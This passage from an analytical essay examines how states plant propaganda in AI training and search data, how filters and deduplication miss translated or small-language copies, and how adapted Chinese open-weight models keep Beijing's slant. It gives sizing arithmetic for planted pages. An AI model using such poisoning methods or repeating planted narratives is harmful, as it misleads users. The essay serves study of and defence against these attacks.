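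An invented name such as Jepp Hansen may be an exception. Like a trigger phrase, it appears in almost no other text, so a few hundred articles might be enough to teach a model that the pilot existed. None of these experiments tested this.

### Defences and the languages they miss

Developers can block the network's sites from an assistant's search results, but the network keeps adding new addresses, and its stories also appear elsewhere. According to Sadeghi, by May 2025 some assistants had stopped citing Pravda sites but were repeating the same false stories from other Russian sources. Developers can also give more weight to reliable sources, but this works poorly in a data void unless the assistant says that it has found nothing trustworthy.

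Filtering the training data is slower but can catch more. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model covering 34 European languages. Its engineers removed sites on public and custom blacklists, including the Pravda network, and deleted repeated passages, but they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by subject and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian text. They acknowledge that this may also have removed ordinary Russians' discussions of these subjects.

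Most filters screen pages for quality, not truth. Graf and colleagues simulated planting biased text in the comment sections of web pages and ran the pages through a standard set of filters. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with their original comments. The filters removed most of the planted text, but mainly because they remove most pages with comments.

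Removing duplicates has a similar weakness because it works by matching wording. It can delete repeated copies of a Serbian article but not a Croatian translation. The Pravda network translates each story into dozens of languages, so a version in each language may escape removal.

Planted text is hardest to dilute in small languages. Tilde collected 397 billion tokens of English but only 0.3 billion of Irish, a language in which the Pravda network also publishes. Suppose that 3,000 planted pages of 1,000 tokens each got past the filters:

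share of the English text = 3 million ÷ 397 billion = 0.0008%

share of the Irish text = 3 million ÷ 0.3 billion = 1%

The network could publish 3,000 pages in less than six days at the rate of its Serbian site. Developers also often repeat text in small languages during training so that the model learns those languages better. Tilde repeated some of this text more than twice, which would also repeat any propaganda that the filters had missed.

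Retrieval also seems more vulnerable in languages with less independent text. Sadeghi reports that tests by *The Times* and a Nordic research group found assistants especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of which have far more independent text.

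Developers could find such problems by auditing their models in every language they offer. However, the standard tests for political and social bias leave out most of the languages Tilde cares about, and Tilde had not run a formal bias evaluation of its own model. Developers also cannot guess the results from a model's purpose. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open-weight models that shared a base but had further training for different language communities, asking them about ten wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the question was in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

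### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Audits cannot show what an assistant would have said if the Pravda network had never existed. For retrieval, a developer could measure the network's effect fairly easily. It could take a random sample of users' questions about politics and the war, in large and small languages, and compare the assistant's answers with and without the network's pages and close copies hidden from its search. This would also show how often the network changes the answers users get, which audits based on 13 or 15 hand-picked claims cannot.

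To test the effect of planted text in pretraining data, researchers would have to train the same model several times on the same corpus, leaving out the network's pages and copies of them in one run. In other runs, they could add invented, harmless claims, varying the number of planted documents and the number of independent documents on the same subject. They would then give all the models identical post-training and question them with web search turned off.

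If the effect depended on the number of planted documents, as it did for triggers, a few hundred articles could change a model's account of a famous event, and flooding would be one of the cheapest tools a state has. If it depended on their share of the text on a subject, 250 articles could dominate a subject with 50 independent pages but would have little effect on one with 50,000. The evidence so far fits the second possibility better, since assistants mostly answer correctly about Bucha, which was widely covered, but fail on questions about invented pilots.

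Such an experiment would be expensive. Tilde used about 1.5 million hours of processor time to train its model once, and the largest developers' models need far more. A medium-sized open-weight model would be a reasonable compromise if the researchers kept the planted share realistic and did not leave the planted text until the end of training. The cheaper retrieval test depends on the developers, because only they have the questions and control the search. Alyukov and colleagues have asked developers to publish summary data on how people use their assistants.

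## Whether states without strong AI developers have a real choice

Training a large model from scratch takes money, chips and engineers that most authoritarian states lack. Their rulers can adapt a model someone else trained, let citizens use foreign assistants, or try to keep AI out. Russia has larger technology companies than most such states, so it shows roughly how much a government can get from its own industry.

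### Russia's dependence on Qwen

Most of Russia's major models began as Qwen, the open-weight family from China's Alibaba. bne IntelliNews reports that tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe found Qwen was the base for Yandex's Alice and the models of T-Bank, the mobile operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries. Only Sber's GigaChat had a different base, and its developers said DeepSeek's V3 had inspired it.

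A company would do this to save training time, according to Yandex's own documentation. Developers normally start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and adjust them until the model predicts text well. Yandex started with the weights of a finished Qwen model and continued training from there, which it said takes about a tenth of the time. According to Res Publica, Sber's head, German Gref, publicly accused Yandex in July 2026 of fine-tuning Qwen to make YandexGPT-5, and Yandex denied it. They may have disagreed only about what counts as fine-tuning, since Yandex admits using Qwen's weights but says it then ran a full training cycle, which is more than the term usually means. Gref also gains if customers think Sber's GigaChat is the only truly Russian model.

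*T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how T-Bank adapted Qwen for Russian. The bank's developers reworked the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before the model reads it, to handle Cyrillic more efficiently. They then trained the model on instructions and on examples of preferred answers. These steps improve the model's Russian, but it still starts with whatever Qwen had learned about the world.

Russia is short of the money, data-centre capacity and advanced chips that an AI developer needs. In July, bne IntelliNews put the budget of all Russian companies for AI hardware at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, while four American companies planned to invest at least $635 billion in 2026. The American figure includes some spending outside AI, but the gap would be enormous without it. One American data centre, xAI's near Memphis, draws about as much power as all of Russia's data centres combined. Sanctions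 block the best chips, and unofficial imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

Businesses have turned to Chinese models directly. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) gives the shares of text that each model processed on Yandex's cloud platform in the first half of the year. Yandex's own models had 54%, Qwen 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%. If all of Yandex's models descend from Qwen, the share of Chinese origin is:

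54% + 21.2% + 13.5% = 88.7%

The true figure is probably lower, because Yandex may have trained some of its models from the beginning.

Sber's deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Fabrichnaya and Bryanski of Reuters that Russia needs two or three original models, not "retrained foreign models", for public services, healthcare and education. But Sber's GigaChat does not seem close to the best Chinese models. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* compares it with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen from the first half of 2025, which both companies have since replaced. United24 Media's *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (2026) reports that even the state oil company Rosneft doubted whether the government's plans for sovereign and national models were feasible.

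The economist Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's weakness in AI on its political system. He argues that without secure property rights and independent courts, founders take their companies abroad, and products like GigaChat survive mainly on government contracts. He also claims that any regime run by a small circle is destined for technological stagnation. China is a counterexample, since its courts answer to the party and its developers lead the world in open-weight models. A large market, plenty of engineers and a government that lets companies grow rich seem to be enough to produce strong developers, at least for now.

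Russia still controls its assistants, whatever models they were built from, because Yandex runs Alice on its own computers and the state can punish it for what Alice says. Even so, officials complain when Alice avoids a question. In February 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev called Alice's creator "a terrible coward" because the assistant would not discuss Ukrainian monuments to the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera, according to RFE/RL (2025).

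### What people use in Belarus, Iran, Turkmenistan and Vietnam

In several smaller states the popular foreign assistant is Chinese. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) uses data from the company's own products to estimate that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia in the second half of 2025. The Russian figure seems inconsistent with Mediascope's, which put Alice far ahead of DeepSeek. Microsoft may undercount Alice, so its figures probably reflect DeepSeek's position among foreign assistants better than its share of the whole market.

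DeepSeek is free and needs no credit card. It is also often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). American companies restrict their services in many of these countries, which has helped DeepSeek, a company that answers to Beijing, win users in Belarus and Iran.

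Belarus has no well-known assistant of its own. Most Belarusians speak Russian, so they can use Alice, made by Russia's Yandex, as easily as China's DeepSeek. Neither company answers to Alexander Lukashenko, the country's ruler, though Russia is his closest ally. If people started using DeepSeek to ask about his elections, he could block it, ask Beijing for help, or steer people to Alice and trust Moscow to protect him.

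Iran once had better prospects. Kiselev recalls that sanctions in the 2010s gave local companies room to build Iranian versions of Amazon and Uber, until members of the elite seized the businesses and many founders gave up. DeepSeek had between 23% and 25% of measured AI assistant use in Iran, according to Ground News' *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, so about three-quarters went to other assistants. VPNs make any estimate for Iran doubtful, however.

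Turkmenistan, in Central Asia, is one of the world's most closed states, and its government controls the connection to the internet. The only evidence on which AI assistants people there use is a chart in the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, which places Turkmenistan among the ten countries where DeepSeek has the largest market share. Because the market is tiny, that share may be only a few thousand people. Neighbouring Kazakhstan, by contrast, has bought ChatGPT accounts for its teachers.

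AI use is growing quickly in most of these places. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the share of people using AI in the first quarter of 2026 was about 31% higher than in the first half of 2025 in Iran, 28% higher in Belarus and 25% higher in Vietnam. That growth makes a later block more disruptive.

Vietnam has the most detailed plans. Its prime minister approved a national AI strategy on 28 August 2026, and the science ministry opened a database of AI systems to help officials monitor and inspect them, according to Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026). A June draft of the strategy called for at least five Vietnamese-language models by 2030, and an August draft called for eight. Viet Nam News' *AI expected to contribute 6% of Việt Nam's GDP by 2030* (2026) reports that under the June draft every civil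 servant would get an account with a government assistant. The June draft also proposed a standard test of Vietnamese models for accuracy, cultural fit and compliance with the country's laws. Vietnamese law punishes propaganda against the state, so a model could fail the test for giving an accurate answer.

Vietnam plans to get some outside help. The American chip company Nvidia has offered to help build locally controlled models from open-source ones, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Building AI capabilities tailored to Vietnam's needs* (2026). The Ministry of Public Security, which polices online speech, will help decide what Vietnamese models learn, because its national data centre is choosing data for training them and for detecting "fake news". But these are targets and proposals, and no Vietnamese assistant yet has an audience like Alice's.

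### Who controls the next version

Vietnam plans to adapt an open-weight model and run it on computers inside the country, as Yandex already does in Russia. No foreign developer has to agree, and none can switch the model off.

The supplier can still withhold the next version of a model. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). Six days later an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration they needed to release models openly and license them abroad.

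Beijing's proposals would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), Beijing wants more oversight when someone transfers the model itself or runs it on servers overseas. But a foreign authoritarian government needs a downloaded copy to have much control. If its citizens use a model that runs in China, their conversations leave the country and the government cannot retrain the model.

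The first approvals suggest that Beijing does not intend to cut anyone off soon. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies could carry on as usual. Vedyakhin also says that access "may simply become more regulated" in AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks* (2026). Copies that Russians or Vietnamese have already downloaded will keep working in any case, but they will fall behind newer foreign assistants, which will give people more reason to switch.

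### What developers could not remove

Open weights come with the political training their first developer gave them. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on whether a second developer can remove that training. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence, paid the China Media Project to produce the report. The team tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some foreign companies building on Chinese models, and found that none was completely free of Beijing's influence.

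The researchers ran most models outside the Chinese companies' own websites, which removed the outer layer of control. They opened a new conversation for each question and asked up to three times when they doubted the first answer. They sorted the slanted answers into two kinds. "Hard propaganda" repeats official slogans, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. "Soft propaganda" looks like an ordinary chatbot answer but limits criticism to one line or surrounds it with Beijing's rebuttals.

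A Japanese company, Abeja, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with a grant from Japan's economy ministry. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, the model listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer, it said it was developed by Alibaba Cloud and "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It acknowledged Japan's control of the disputed Senkaku Islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but said the islands were Chinese when the question also included the Chinese name.

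NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users, builds on DeepSeek's V3. When Colville and colleagues asked it in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced reply. When they mistakenly typed "it's own country", it replied that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. They think small oddities like this push an adapted model back towards its original training. This is plausible, since the Malaysian developers presumably trained it mostly on well-formed questions. But a single example is weak evidence, because these models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next.

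To find out what Qwen3 had learned to do, the researchers also began its reasoning for it, with a sentence saying that it had to remember its training about China. Qwen3 continued with a list of rules, including to keep the answer positive and avoid criticism. This is weak evidence on its own, because such an opening can lead a model to make up rules. But the China Media Project had tried the same method with questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, and there the rules were to be neutral, according to CEIAS. The difference suggests that Qwen3 learned to treat China as a special case.

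These results seem to conflict with those of the European researchers who removed the censorship from a DeepSeek model, probably because the two groups removed different things. Switching off refusals makes a model answer questions about Tiananmen Square, so developers who test only such questions conclude that they have removed the censorship. But the model may still describe Xinjiang in Beijing's words, because that slant doesn't depend on refusals. To correct it, developers have to know which claims are slanted and train the model against them one subject at a time, and few have the money or the knowledge of China to do so.

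The tests are qualitative, with only a few questions for each model, so they cannot show how often ordinary users would get such answers. They also did not include models that foreign companies built on Llama or other American weights, which would have been a useful comparison. But they show that several developers failed to remove Beijing's positions from their models, including one whose government has a territorial dispute with China.

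### Whose line the state adopts

A government that adapts a Chinese model gets Beijing's positions on subjects that matter to Beijing, unless it pays to remove them. Many rulers won't mind. Belarus, for example, has no quarrel with China over Taiwan or Xinjiang, so Lukashenko gains nothing by correcting the model.

Vietnam disputes islands in the South China Sea with China, and anger over them has brought Vietnamese people into the streets. CEIAS found high failure rates among all four Chinese models on territorial questions, including each country's position on the South China Sea. NurAI's answers about an area claimed by China, Malaysia and Indonesia changed with the language of the question. A Vietnamese state assistant that called the islands Chinese would cause a scandal, so Hanoi has a strong reason to retrain any Chinese model thoroughly or to start from Nvidia's offer. Vietnam is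 nonetheless one of at least eight countries that have signed an agreement on AI cooperation with China's planning commission since March 2025, according to Colville and colleagues.

Chinese developers, however, had no reason to teach their models a foreign ruler's own line. When CEIAS asked in English how each country treats its political opposition, Kimi's answers turned to China 69% of the time and DeepSeek's 19%. Such answers do a foreign ruler no harm, but they don't promote him either. The rest of DeepSeek's answers stayed on the subject, and some would displease him.

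Local developers can adapt a foreign model to their own government's positions. Colville and colleagues asked a model that a university in the UAE had built on Qwen2.5 about abuses in prisons the UAE ran in Yemen. It gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and said the government denied wrongdoing. The model's general tendency to defer to governments may have come from Qwen, but Beijing had little reason to teach it Emirati denials about Yemen. Those more likely came from Arabic text or from the university's own training. Indian companies that built on DeepSeek likewise produced models that refused questions about Narendra Modi's democratic record.

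Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, cites a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen3 that repeated Beijing's narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The softening may have been unintended, because a model trained to describe one government as making "significant progress" may describe others the same way. That would make Chinese open-weight models useful to rulers even if they never asked for favourable treatment. The Ugandan developers may instead have softened the criticism out of caution, and one chatbot is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

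### Four questions for each state

A state's options depend largely on whether it can block foreign assistants without doing itself too much harm, whether it controls a usable model, whether it dominates the text in its language, and whether it has something that foreign developers want.

| State | Can it block at bearable cost? | Does it control a usable model? | Does it dominate its language? | Does it have what developers want? |
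|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, and it already does | Yes, several of the world's best open-weight models | Yes | Little for American companies, which do not serve it |
| Russia | Increasingly, since American companies already exclude most Russians | Yes, but mostly on Chinese weights | Largely, though Ukrainians and exiles also write in Russian | No, because of sanctions |
| UAE | Only at a high cost to its economy | Yes, though weaker than ChatGPT | No, it shares Arabic with more than twenty countries | Yes: capital, electricity and data centres |
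| Vietnam | Not easily until its own assistants are good | Not yet; it plans several by 2030 | Yes, since most speakers live there | Partly: a large, growing market |
| Turkmenistan | Yes, because few people would notice | No known one | Probably, but little text exists | Very little |

A block angers fewer people when a domestic product can replace the foreign one, as Pan and Roberts argued about GitHub. Microsoft estimates that 64% of working-age people in the UAE used AI by the end of 2025, the highest rate in the world, and the government promotes the country to investors as a place to build AI. Blocking ChatGPT would hurt that effort even if an Emirati model could answer most questions.

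A state that dominates the text in its language benefits without any effort, as the comparison of 37 countries suggests. Vietnam already has this advantage in the foreign assistants its citizens use. So few pages exist in Turkmen that Turkmenistan's government could dominate most subjects by publishing a modest number of its own, but developers have little commercial reason to make their assistants good at the language. Turkmens who want a capable assistant will probably write to it in Russian, and Moscow's text has far more influence on answers in Russian than Ashgabat's.

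A state that answers no to the second question could also buy a finished assistant from another authoritarian government. Vedyakhin offered one to poorer countries in an interview with Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*. He admitted that it would at first be slower and "not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek", but promised "it will align with your values".

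Sber may struggle to supply GigaChat to other states, since its chief executive, Herman Gref, was discussing buying Chinese chips for the model in May. A state that bought GigaChat would also depend on Sber for every update. Turkmenistan competes with Russia to sell gas, so its officials would have to check what a Russian assistant told their citizens about that competition.
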